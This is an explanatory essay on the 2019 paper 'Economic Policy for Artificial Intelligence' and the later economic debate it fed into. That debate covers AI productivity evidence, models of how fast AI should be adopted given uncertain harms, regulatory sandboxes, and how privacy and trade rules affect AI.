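# Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's "Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence" (2019)

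## What the paper argues

*Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a survey by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, three economists at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. They treat recent progress in artificial intelligence as a fall in the price of prediction, and ask which government policies affect how fast the technology spreads and which can address its effects on workers and markets. The paper circulated in June 2018 as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organisation, and appeared the next year in *Innovation Policy and the Economy*.

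"Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence" grew out of a conference that the NBER held in Toronto in September 2017. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also edited the conference volume, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*. In its introduction, they wrote that there was little economic research on AI and that the existing research drew on past technologies such as factory robots. The policy paper relies heavily on that volume. It contains no new data or model, so the strength of each claim depends on the study behind it, and many of those studies were not about AI.

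Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb all have financial or professional ties to AI. In disclosures attached to a 2025 paper, they list their roles at the Creative Destruction Lab, a Toronto program for young science and technology companies. Agrawal founded the program, Gans is its chief economist and Goldfarb is its chief data scientist. Agrawal and Gans report royalties from their books on the economics of AI, and Gans also reports antitrust consulting and stakes in several startups. Goldfarb reports "no direct conflicts of interest" but lists a consulting company, shares in large technology firms and investments in several AI startups. On the *Disclosure* page of agrawal.ca, Agrawal also reports co-founding the robotics company Sanctuary AI and working with Google on economics research.

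These statements date from years after the paper, so they don't establish what interests each author held in 2018. Still, people in this position tend to gain when firms adopt AI quickly, which is a reason to check their claims about slow adoption against other people's evidence. Their interests are mixed, though, as Goldfarb's clients have included the US Federal Trade Commission and Canada's Competition Bureau as well as Microsoft and Meta.

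### Prediction and judgment

Agrawal and colleagues define prediction as using known information to generate new information. This includes forecasting as well as tasks such as identifying a face in a photograph or translating a sentence. Early AI researchers wrote rules by hand, and by the 1980s it was clear that such systems failed outside tightly controlled settings. Machine learning, the branch of statistics behind the recent advances, instead has a computer learn patterns from examples. The important change for economists is that a prediction of a given accuracy now costs much less, so people buy more predictions and find new uses for them.

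In an example with invented numbers, a doctor sees 100 patients with the same cough and knows that 20 have pneumonia, but not which 20. Treating a healthy patient does one unit of harm, and leaving a sick one untreated does nine. Without more information, the doctor treats everybody, which does 80 units of harm, because treating nobody would do 180. Now a cheap model uses X-rays to sort the patients into 20 who each have an 80% chance of pneumonia and 80 who each have a 5% chance. The doctor treats the first group and sends the second home. Four people get treatment they didn't need and four sick people go untreated, so the harm falls to 40 units (4 plus 36).

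The model makes the probability cheaper to obtain, so it becomes worth scanning patients whom nobody would have sent to a specialist. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use "judgment" for deciding how bad a missed case is compared with a needless treatment, which is the nine in this example. Before the model, the doctor had little reason to think hard about that ratio, since any value above four led to the same decision. Now the ratio can affect who should be treated, though if a missed case is 25 times as bad, the doctor should still treat everyone. The general rule is to treat when the chance of illness exceeds 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the ratio. The model estimates the chance of illness, but somebody still has to choose *k*. This is why the authors, in their 2018 book *Prediction Machines* and related papers, expect judgment to become more valuable as prediction gets cheaper.

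This was a fair description of the leading systems in 2018, but it fits today's systems less well. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), gives a recent OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. It also points to models completing longer and longer software tasks. Galor (2026) titles an NBER paper *The Third Great Transition: From Human-Bound to Autonomous AI-Driven Innovation*. An agent that splits a job into steps, acts, checks the result and tries again does much more than give a doctor a percentage. The worse problem for the theory is that a model trained on people's choices can estimate *k* too. If a machine can predict what the doctor would have judged, cheaper prediction may lower the value of judgment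 instead of raising it.

The best reply is that the definition covers any use of known information to produce new information, regardless of how the machine works or how long its answer is. A proof is new information produced from axioms and earlier mathematics. An agent's steps are predictions about which action will reach a goal that a person chose. The reply also accounts for why agents have done best in mathematics and software. Judging the output in those fields takes little effort, because checking a proof or testing a program gives a clear result, so people have less to add.

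The definition still holds if "prediction" includes proving theorems and running a project, but a fall in the price of prediction then means roughly that thinking has become cheaper. That gives a government much less help in working out which human skills will keep their value.

### Why the gains should come late

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb class AI as a general purpose technology, like the steam engine, electrification and the internet. Economists use the term for a technology that spreads across many industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. In 2018 the evidence of improvement was mostly in narrow tasks such as image recognition, where error rates had fallen by a factor of about ten between 2010 and 2016. The Federal Reserve economists judge that AI now has all three characteristics.

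Technologies of this kind usually pay off slowly, and electric motors are the standard example. They cut energy costs, but most of the productivity gain came from letting owners redesign factories and build them in new places. Agrawal and colleagues call the work of devising these new layouts co-invention, and describe it as costly and slow. They borrow a chart from Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson that compares labor productivity during the first 50 years of portable power, from about 1890, with labor productivity since information technology came into wide use around 1970. The effects of portable power may have taken close to 50 years to arrive, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that AI deserves "some patience". The inference is reasonable, though it rests largely on one precedent.

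The paper also gives a reason that AI could speed up growth. AI may also be what the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern call an invention of a method of invention, a tool that makes discovery itself faster. They counted scientific publications and found a sharp rise in the use of machine learning in fields outside computer science. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in a model that if AI helps to produce ideas, growth could continue exponentially without any increase in the number of people producing them. That matters because other economists have found that ideas are getting harder to find. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb therefore expect a slow start, possibly followed by an acceleration, but they give no dates for either. Baily, Byrne and colleagues later reached much the same position on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and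 code. They argued that it fits both descriptions, but that bringing a revolutionary technology into an economy has always taken a long time.

### What economists have measured so far

US labor productivity has picked up. It rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Syverson, one of the three economists behind the portable-power chart, reviewed the longer record in August 2026 for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), a policy research organisation. Output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. Ten years at the higher rate would make GDP per person 7% higher than it would otherwise have been. That is a substantial gain, but productivity grew faster in the computer boom of 1995 to 2004, at nearly 3% a year.

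AI may not have caused the pickup. Syverson notes that it began while investment in AI was still small, and at the same time as business formation and job changes rose as the country emerged from the pandemic. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far, and they trace the recent improvement mostly to factors that predate generative AI.

If AI were already raising productivity, productivity growth should have picked up most in the industries that use it most. Syverson tested this by comparing the change in each sector's contribution to productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the share of its firms using AI. The correlation is positive but too weak to rule out chance. This is largely because retail productivity accelerated although few retailers use AI. Leaving retail out more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson admits that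 dropping a sector because it doesn't fit is "thin statistical ice".

Productivity growth was most striking in the information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. Output per worker there grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.17% in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But the sector employs only 1.8% of workers, and its productivity had already been growing by an average of 7.68% a year since 2010. It also contains the data centers that run AI, so part of the jump may come from selling AI services rather than from workers using them.

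Surveying executives lets researchers ask about AI directly. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, questioned nearly 750 finance chiefs and similar executives around the end of 2025. On average, the executives credited AI with a 1.8% rise in labor productivity that year. The researchers also calculated the gain from the changes in revenue and employment that the same executives attributed to AI, and got much lower figures of about 0.8% in skilled services and finance and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. They think the gap probably reflects revenue that hasn't arrived yet and quality improvements that don't show up in sales figures. They may be right, but executives who have just paid for a technology also have a motive to think well of it.

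A larger survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), had less favorable results. It covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on productivity at their own firm over the previous three years, though on average the executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three. In a later revision, reported by Orrell in *THE DAILY SCRAPE* (2026), executives estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the past three years and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three.

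Gains on particular tasks can be far bigger. Lichtenberg's *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found a productivity boost of about 30% in two specific uses of AI, but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy. Both results can be true partly because many people still don't use the tools. Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed American workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and called adoption "widespread but shallow" because people in many occupations use generative AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half of workers do.

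All of this is consistent with the 2018 paper, but also with the view of skeptics such as Robert Gordon, who argued that future inventions were unlikely to match those of 1870 to 1970. Syverson's account of the delay makes the two views harder to tell apart. While firms retrain staff and redesign their processes, national accounts record the cost of that work but not the asset it builds, so measured productivity is at first too low and later too high. Syverson and two co-authors found that the first phase could last well over a decade for other technologies, so the theory is hard to refute with only eight years of weak numbers. The sector comparison is a better test, and so far it slightly favors the view that AI is having an effect.

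### The two-part scheme

The authors sort policy by whether it acts on the spread of AI or on the results.

| Part | Policy | What is at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Research support and intellectual property | Speeding up invention without shutting out competitors and later inventors |
| Diffusion | Privacy | How much personal data firms may use to make predictions |
| Diffusion | Trade | Whether countries will relax their privacy rules to get ahead in AI |
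| Diffusion | Liability | Who pays when an AI product does harm |
| Consequences | Labor, education and the social safety net | Displaced workers and the distribution of the gains |
| Consequences | Antitrust | Whether a lead in data turns into a monopoly |

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb single out privacy, trade and liability rules as the ones likely to affect AI differently from other technologies. Most of the rest is familiar, and in a column for VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, they wrote that "much of economic policy for AI is simply economic policy". But they expect a badly designed policy to do more harm with AI than with other technologies, because AI has so many uses and may change how people invent things.

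The paper's division of policy into diffusion and consequences shapes how it treats harm from AI. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb discuss physical harm under liability, which they place under diffusion, so they consider accidents mainly for their effect on the incentive to invest. The half on consequences covers jobs, inequality and competition. Neither half has a category for misuse or for people losing control of AI systems.

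### Artificial general intelligence, and speed

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb acknowledged the main limit of their argument, which is that it sets aside artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. They called AGI "still-speculative" and noted that experts disagreed about when it would arrive. At a Toronto conference in October 2017, Ben Goertzel of the Artificial General Intelligence Society expected it in seven years. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, gave a median date of 2040, and Gary Marcus, often a skeptic, gave a range of 30 to 70 years. If AGI were imminent, they wrote, past general purpose technologies would probably be a poor guide, and the policy problem would be whether institutions could keep up. Their reliance on history is sound only if machine learning still needs many other advances before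 it is widely useful.

Goertzel's seven years ended in 2024, and the condition now looks much less remote. AI produces new results in mathematics, and AI coding tools are speeding up AI research itself. The productivity figures still look like those of a slow general purpose technology, but they reflect what firms have done with earlier models, so they can't rule out the exception that the authors wrote into their argument. The authors have since taken up that case in a chapter on transformative AI called "Genius on Demand", for which Agrawal and Goldfarb made disclosures in October 2025.

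The 2018 paper is milder about the speed of AI adoption than Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's later writing against slowing it. They write that economists worry AI will spread "too slowly not too quickly", and cite Austan Goolsbee's chapter in the Toronto volume, *Public Policy in an AI Economy* (2019). The citation is slightly awkward because Goolsbee's abstract emphasizes how much the speed of adoption matters for the job market and for inequality between people and between places. That could be read as a reason to fear fast change as easily as slow.

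Agrawal and colleagues look for a balance between the spread of AI and other things a society values. They don't argue for deregulation, and they oppose no regulation outright. For example, they think that privacy rules generally slow the adoption of technologies that rely on data, but add that if privacy is a fundamental right, people should be willing to give something up for it.

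## Whether AI should be adopted quickly or slowly

In 2018, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treated slow adoption of AI as a more likely problem than fast adoption. The debate changed in 2023, when computer scientists and AI developers argued that the technology was moving too fast, and some economists saw a case for delay. The signatories of an open letter that year called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.

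In his slides *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Goldfarb considered what economics could contribute to each of the letter's four questions. He answered "Wrong question!" to whether we should automate away all the jobs, and asked instead how people would spend their time and how society would share out income. He noted that economists had done little research on propaganda. On machines that might replace people, he quoted a passage suggesting that humans could get by on the scarce resources they already own, provided the law stopped them from selling them. He took no position on the pause itself. His closing list of open questions covers productivity, inequality, fake media and market power, but omits loss of control, the gravest risk raised in the letter.

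In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Gans argued more directly against delay. He thought there was already good evidence of AI's benefits, while the harms people feared, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, were uncertain and similar to those once feared from the internet. He mostly set catastrophe aside because he linked it to AGI rather than to AI as it then existed.

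Gans's main argument is about how governments find out whether a technology is harmful. If they can find out only by letting people use it, which he calls learning by doing, delaying adoption also delays the discovery. If tests or the passage of time can reveal harm without wide use, which he calls lab learning, waiting makes more sense.

### Gans's model with numbers

The model has two periods. As an invented example, suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit *b* of 1 in each period, and that a harmful AI would also do damage *d* of 4. The chance *μ* that AI is harmful is 26%, and results in the second period count *δ* = 0.9 times as much as results in the first. If AI is harmful, using it in a share *x* of the economy reveals the harm with probability *x*, so full use always reveals it and use in a tenth of the economy has a 10% chance of doing so.

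A government that ignored learning would reject AI, because the expected value of a period of full use is *b* − *μd* = −0.04. But if people can stop using AI once they discover harm, full adoption is worth *b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*. The last term is the expected benefit of continuing if AI turns out to be safe, which is 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.666, so the total is 0.626.

Now suppose that the government allows no use in the first period while laboratories run tests that detect a harmful AI with probability *λ*. Everyone adopts AI in the second period unless the tests find harm. This plan is worth *δ*[(1 − *μ*)*b* + *μ*(1 − *λ*)(*b* − *d*)], which comes to 0.702*λ* − 0.036, or 0.666 if the tests are perfect. Waiting beats full adoption only if *λ* is above about 0.94.

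The answer changes if nobody can undo adoption. Full adoption now brings an expected loss in both periods, for a total value of −0.076, which is worse than never using AI. Partial adoption is better because, if a warning comes, only part of the economy is stuck with AI. If a share *x* of the economy adopts it, the value is −0.036 + 0.662*x* − 0.702*x*², which peaks at 0.12 when *x* is about 47%. The formula in Gans's January 2024 draft gives about 52%, but the payoffs imply 47%. Waiting is worth the same as before, since nobody has adopted anything yet, so it is the best choice once tests catch about 22% of harms.

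| First-period choice | Value if reversible | Value if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Full adoption | 0.626 | −0.076 |
| Adoption at 47% | 0.276 | 0.120 |
| Wait, with tests that catch half of harms | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| Wait, with perfect tests | 0.666 | 0.666 |

Gans's case for speed also depends on the size of the harm. With these payoffs and reversible adoption, trying AI is better than never using it if the chance of harm is below about 39%. If the damage were 100 times the benefit instead of four times, the limit would be about 1.9%. The argument works for the moderate harms he had in mind but doesn't automatically extend to catastrophic ones. Gans also notes that measures to reduce damage, such as better cybersecurity, weaken the learning argument for fast adoption, because there is less to gain from discovering a smaller harm.

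### The case for going slowly

Gans was replying to Acemoglu and Lensman, two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) cites "Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence" as early work on AI that didn't focus on how society learns about damage from new technologies. Acemoglu and Lensman built a model of that process, in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster.

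The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses (a "disaster"), and some of the industries that have adopted it would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. The best policy is therefore to start with the industries where the damage would be smallest and add the others as confidence grows.

Private firms would move faster than this, because they consider only the harm that falls on them. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Industries may also adopt AI in the wrong order, because those that could do the most harm to the public aren't always those with the most to lose themselves. A tax on each industry equal to the expected harm that its firms ignore would correct both problems, but a government would need to know a lot about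 each industry to set it.

Their most surprising result is that faster improvement can justify slower adoption. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Rapid growth also makes the distant future matter more, so a few years' delay does little harm compared with being stuck permanently with a harmful technology. The result holds only when the damage exceeds the value of what the technology produces. Otherwise, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

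In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the new technology couldn't switch back to the old one, and the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and society discounts the future at 4% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

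These figures are sensitive to their assumptions. When society discounts losses at 4% a year, a permanent loss counts as 500 times its first-year size if losses grow at 3.8% a year, but only about 71 times if they grow at 2.6%. The figures also assume that the two technologies start out equally good, so early users would take a risk for almost no gain. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula then implies that no industry should adopt AI for about 18 years in the slower-growth case, or about nine in the faster one. If AI instead started out 30% better than the old technology in every industry, a few industries should adopt it immediately, though full adoption would still take about 33 years with slower growth. The exact delays deserve little weight, but the reasons for leaving the most dangerous uses until last don't depend on them.

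### Finding harm before wide use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about AI's harms at the same speed no matter how many industries use it. They defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses without wide adoption, but they concede that early use might help society learn. Gans assumes that learning rises in proportion to use. In practice, the relationship probably lies between these two assumptions, and it depends on the harm.

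Gans accepts that testing before release works well for medicines and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory as inside it. He thinks it works less well when the effect depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change behavior once everybody uses it. An AI tool might discourage students at first by making assessment harder, then later give them better ways to learn. An early test could therefore block a useful tool.

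In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) take a position between the two models. They assume that a release to a small group can reveal a lot, with the first users providing most of the information. When the expected harm is low enough, their regulator allows full release immediately. Otherwise it caps the number of users, looks at the results, and then approves the product or orders its withdrawal.

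This assumption makes a large difference to Gans's example. Suppose that releasing AI to 5% of users catches 60% of harms instead of 5%. If adoption is irreversible, starting with that release is worth about 0.36, three times the best result from learning by doing in the table. If adoption is reversible, it is worth about 0.38, but full adoption is still better, at 0.626. Small trials are therefore most valuable where mistakes are hard to undo.

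Guerreiro and colleagues prefer approval to taxes because developers may sincerely expect less harm than the regulator does. A tax on damage won't deter a developer who thinks its product is safe. A tax set in advance could correct for this optimism, but only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be worried. The weakness of the argument is that Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs. A regulator who was far too fearful could block useful products, and that would count as a success in their model.

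Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, which Guerreiro and colleagues describe as exactly this kind of trial. The project counts against the view that governments must allow mass use before anyone can learn about harm, at least for dangers that a limited group can look for. But it can't show how a model would change schools or elections once everybody had it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, holds a view closer to Gans's. He told an interviewer that the only way to deal with the risks was to release products and learn.

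### Sandboxes and regulatory holidays

Agrawal and Gans returned to the subject in "Transformative AI and the Increase in Returns to Experimentation", an essay in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025). Wladawsky-Berger (2026), who quotes it at length, explains their idea of a "genius supply shock". They expect cheap and plentiful AI to outperform people in many fields before organizations are ready for it. Much of the new ability will go unused because firms have fixed contracts and procedures and can't check all of the AI's proposals. Firms will also experiment too little and may keep what they learn to themselves.

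Agrawal and Gans propose remedies that include regulatory sandboxes and regulatory holidays, according to Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”*. A sandbox lets people use a technology under limited or relaxed rules while officials watch the effects. A holiday suspends rules for a time. Agrawal and Gans say that policy shouldn't compromise safety excessively, but all three problems they list make adoption too slow: firms guarding their discoveries, restrictions prompted by worries such as safety, and backlogs at cautious agencies. They don't similarly describe how adoption might go too fast.

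Economists who favor caution also recommend sandboxes, but stricter ones. Acemoglu and Lensman would let industries with low potential for harm choose whether to use the technology, and have the government bar the rest from using it until a set date. Guerreiro and colleagues want to limit the number of users until a decision is made on wider use. Under either plan, many developers would face more restrictions than they do without regulation, so economists who use the word "sandbox" disagree about what the policy should be.

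Holidays are harder to justify from Gans's model, where fast adoption is beneficial because the government notices harm and then stops it. Without monitoring during a holiday, the government would not notice the harm, and if the holiday proved politically impossible to end, the government could not stop it.

Guerreiro and colleagues count more than 50 regulators that have adopted sandboxes since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the idea in 2015. There is some evidence that sandboxes attract firms. In a 2020 World Bank analysis cited by the Cato Institute's *AI sandbox*, 88% of regulators said that their programs had succeeded in attracting new innovators and experimentation. The regulators were judging their own programs, though, and the figure doesn't measure whether those programs detect harm.

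### Undoing adoption

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can switch it off, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Habits can make adoption permanent too. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to roll back the use of language models even if it became clear that the models harmed learning.

Reorganization, which produced most of the gains from electric motors, also makes adoption harder to reverse. A firm that has redesigned its work, retrained its staff and stopped hiring for the old jobs can't easily go back. The deeper adoption that raises productivity is therefore the hardest to reverse.

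Bick and colleagues found that American workers made only shallow use of generative AI, which suggests that many employers could still give it up without much difficulty. Gans's reversible case fits such uses better, and there is a good argument for letting people experiment with them. That argument weakens as firms rebuild around AI, so policymakers should reconsider any policy based on early experience before that happens.

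Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release more simply. Their regulator approves a product if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbids it otherwise, with no option to run a trial. This seems too crude, because even a permanent release to a few users leaves everyone else unexposed. That is why partial adoption does best in the irreversible version of Gans's example.

Governments can also make it easier to change course. Gans recommends funding several designs for AI, even if one dominates the market, so that a safer alternative exists if the leading design turns out to be harmful. He compares AI with nuclear power, where military needs shaped early technology choices at the expense of safety and efficiency.

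### Whether past technologies are still a guide

The 2018 paper did not extend its argument from history to AGI, but Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have since studied something close to that case. *Genius on Demand* (2025) models AI that can create new knowledge. In the short run, human geniuses move to the questions furthest from what is known, where they have the greatest advantage over AI. In the long run, AI may completely displace routine workers if it becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses.

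AI capabilities have improved quickly. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the best of six leading models initially scored 8.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many academic fields, and that a few models had passed 40% by March 2026.

History may still be a good guide to the benefits. Agrawal and Gans's explanation of idle capacity fits the small productivity gains so far. But history is a weaker guide to how much time governments have to correct mistakes. In Gans's model, people use the same AI in the second period that they tried in the first. If a much stronger system replaces it within months, experience with the old system and laboratory tests of it are less informative about the new one. Gans set catastrophe aside because AGI wasn't the technology in question, and that reason has also become weaker.

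The paper's assumption that AGI is far off is partly out of date. Agrawal and Gans now propose making institutions adapt faster. Slowing the technology would also help institutions keep up, and how long organizations take to change is no reason to rule that out.

### Slowing use and slowing development

The 2023 letter's signatories wanted laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, and said they weren't asking for a pause on AI development in general. Gans nevertheless describes the proposal as "a pause on AI adoption". *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his study, extends the study's conclusion to AI research as well as AI use, but notes that it depends on whether people can reverse adoption.

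But *x* in Gans's model measures only how widely people use an existing AI. A pause on training stronger systems wouldn't lower *x*. People could keep using current systems, and governments could keep learning from them. Gans's reasoning might even support such a pause, because it would leave more time to discover the harms of one generation before the next arrived. However, a pause would also delay the benefits of better systems, which his model doesn't measure.

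Acemoglu and Lensman don't settle the question either. In their model, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. In practice, sales help pay for training, so strict limits on use would probably slow development too. The losses from waiting would then be larger than in their example, because the technology would improve less in the meantime.

Both models also assume that a technology nobody has adopted does no damage. This is reasonable for an unused medicine, but a laboratory can use an unreleased AI agent on its own code and experiments, and withholding the agent from the public won't prevent any harm it causes there. Limits on adoption wouldn't address that risk unless they covered the developer's own use, whereas a pause on training could prevent the stronger system from being built.

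## Whether privacy, trade and liability rules slow AI down

Governments mostly affect the spread of AI through rules with other purposes, such as those on privacy, trade and liability. The evidence that privacy rules reduce the use of data is fairly good. The evidence that trade rules slow AI down is weaker, and some evidence suggests that liability rules do the opposite.

### Privacy rules

Many of the examples that machine learning needs are records of people's behavior, purchases or illnesses. In their VoxEU column, Agrawal and colleagues say that people may refuse to deal with firms that could misuse their data if the law protects them too little, but too much protection prevents firms from using data to innovate. In theory, a stricter law could therefore raise or lower the supply of data, so they rely on earlier research for their view that such laws generally slow adoption.

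Some of that research is about banner advertising. In *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, Goldfarb and Tucker (2011) studied European rules that made it harder for internet firms to collect data about their customers. They used survey answers from 3.3 million people across 9,596 ad campaigns. Chance determined who saw each ad, so they could measure how well it worked by comparing the answers of people who saw it with those of people who didn't. Goldfarb and Trefler report in *AI and International Trade* (2017) that after the rules took effect in 2004, European ads became about 65% less effective relative to ads elsewhere, mainly in the United States. This shows how much personal data was worth to advertisers but not how much the public lost, because a less persuasive ad may do the viewer no harm.

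Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker's study of medical records found that state privacy rules reduce electronic medical sharing by 24%, according to INFORMS. Electronic records are more useful to a hospital when its neighbors can exchange them, so when one hospital adopted them, others nearby became 7% more likely to follow. That effect disappeared in states with hospital privacy laws, according to the University of Virginia, where Miller works.

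Neither study is about AI, but ad targeting and medical records both depend on data about identifiable people, as does an AI system that predicts who will fall ill. The comparison fits today's leading systems less well, because language models learn largely from published text.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, provided a much larger test. It requires firms to secure personal data, record how they use it, report breaches and delete data on request. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used the records of a large cloud-computing company to follow tens of thousands of firms from 2015 to 2021. They compared EU firms with similar American firms in the same industries, before and after the law. Two years after it took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing relative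 to the American ones. Part of that fall was intended, since the GDPR requires firms to delete personal records they have no good reason to keep.

Demirer and colleagues then estimated that an average rise of 22% in the price of data would have led firms to make the same changes. The effect on total costs is far smaller.

| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in variable production costs |
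|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

The figures in the second column are low because data accounts for only 23% of firms' combined spending on data and computing, and both are a small part of their total costs. Across the EU industries in the study, the extra cost still comes to €18.1 billion a year. Larger firms faced smaller increases.

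AI developers could suffer more than these averages suggest. Demirer and colleagues find that firms can't easily replace data with computing. When data becomes 10% more expensive, firms reduce their use of it relative to computing by only 3% to 4%. A company that needs chest X-rays to train a diagnostic model can't make up for missing scans by buying more processors. The estimates also leave out any effect on innovation.

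Patents give some idea of how privacy rules affect AI development. VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025) describes a study of patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. After the GDPR, applicants with more exposure to EU markets filed more patents for AI that needs little data and fewer for AI that needs a lot. The law also appears to have reduced the total number of AI patents in the EU and strengthened established firms. *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*, a summary by the Bay Area Council, a business group, cites another study that estimated the reduction at 10.8% relative to countries outside the GDPR.

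By contrast, a student thesis at Lund University, *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel and found no significant change in the number or kind of AI patents. With only five countries, though, a fall of a tenth would be easy to miss. Both Rydfors's data and the 57-country data stop in 2021, before the boom in generative AI, and patents record inventions rather than their use.

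*Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (Koski, 2025) found a similar pattern in pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, which depend on health data. Large firms in these industries cut research spending significantly after stricter privacy laws came in. ITIF, an American think tank, makes a broader claim in *GDPR reduced EU VC investment in technology 26 percent* (2025), citing a fall in European venture investment relative to the United States. But many other things have drawn investors to American technology firms since 2018, so that comparison alone doesn't show that the GDPR caused the whole gap.

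Some evidence also supports the other half of the trade-off. Demirer and colleagues cite research showing that data became more valuable to advertisers on average after the GDPR, and other research showing that ad targeting improved. Firms may have ended up with less but better data, from people willing to share it.

### Trade and the race to the bottom

Young firms usually grow in their home market first, so the home country's rules affect them most. If strict privacy rules hold back a country's AI firms, its government has a reason to relax those rules, and other governments may then do the same. Goldfarb and Trefler compare this possible "race to the bottom" with earlier ones in labor and environmental standards.

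Trade negotiators tend to make the opposite complaint, that foreign privacy laws are disguised protectionism. American negotiators wanted Canada to weaken its privacy laws, and Goldfarb and Trefler thought weakening them would help Canadian firms against American ones in the long run. Goldfarb and Trefler were more suspicious of laws that require firms to keep data inside a country, and of privileged access to government data. For example, Ontario's government holds unusually rich health records on 14 million people, and giving only Canadian firms access to them would amount to a subsidy.

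A country gains from winning such a race only if something, such as a large lead in data, keeps new firms out of the AI industry. If anyone can enter, new firms will keep arriving until competition removes the extra profits, and the country will have given up privacy for very little.

A country could also gain if AI firms learn from their neighbors. In one of Goldfarb and Trefler's models, a firm's output is *Q*ᵃ × *F*(*L*, *K*), where *L* is labor, *K* is capital, *Q* is the output of the whole industry and *a* is between 0 and 1. Suppose *a* is 0.1 and *Q* counts only national output. If one country's industry is twice as large as another's, its firms produce 7% more with the same workers and machines, which is enough to capture the world market. If *Q* is world output, firms everywhere get the same benefit, and relaxing the rules gives a country no advantage.

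Goldfarb and Trefler couldn't say whether the benefits of AI knowledge stay local or spread to other countries. Researchers cluster in a few cities, which suggests that some knowledge stays local, but they also publish their algorithms for anyone to use. An earlier study of the 1980s memory-chip industry found that the benefits of knowledge there were entirely international.

So far, most countries have moved towards stricter privacy law, at least on paper. By early 2022, 157 countries had passed data and privacy legislation, according to a count that Demirer and colleagues cite. Chander and Schwartz found in *Privacy and/or Trade* that more than 60 countries outside the EU now assess whether another country's privacy laws are good enough for personal data to be sent there. A government that relaxes its rules therefore risks cutting its firms off from foreign data. But counting laws may miss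 part of the problem, because a country can keep a strict law without enforcing it, and the evidence of a race to the bottom in labor standards concerns enforcement.

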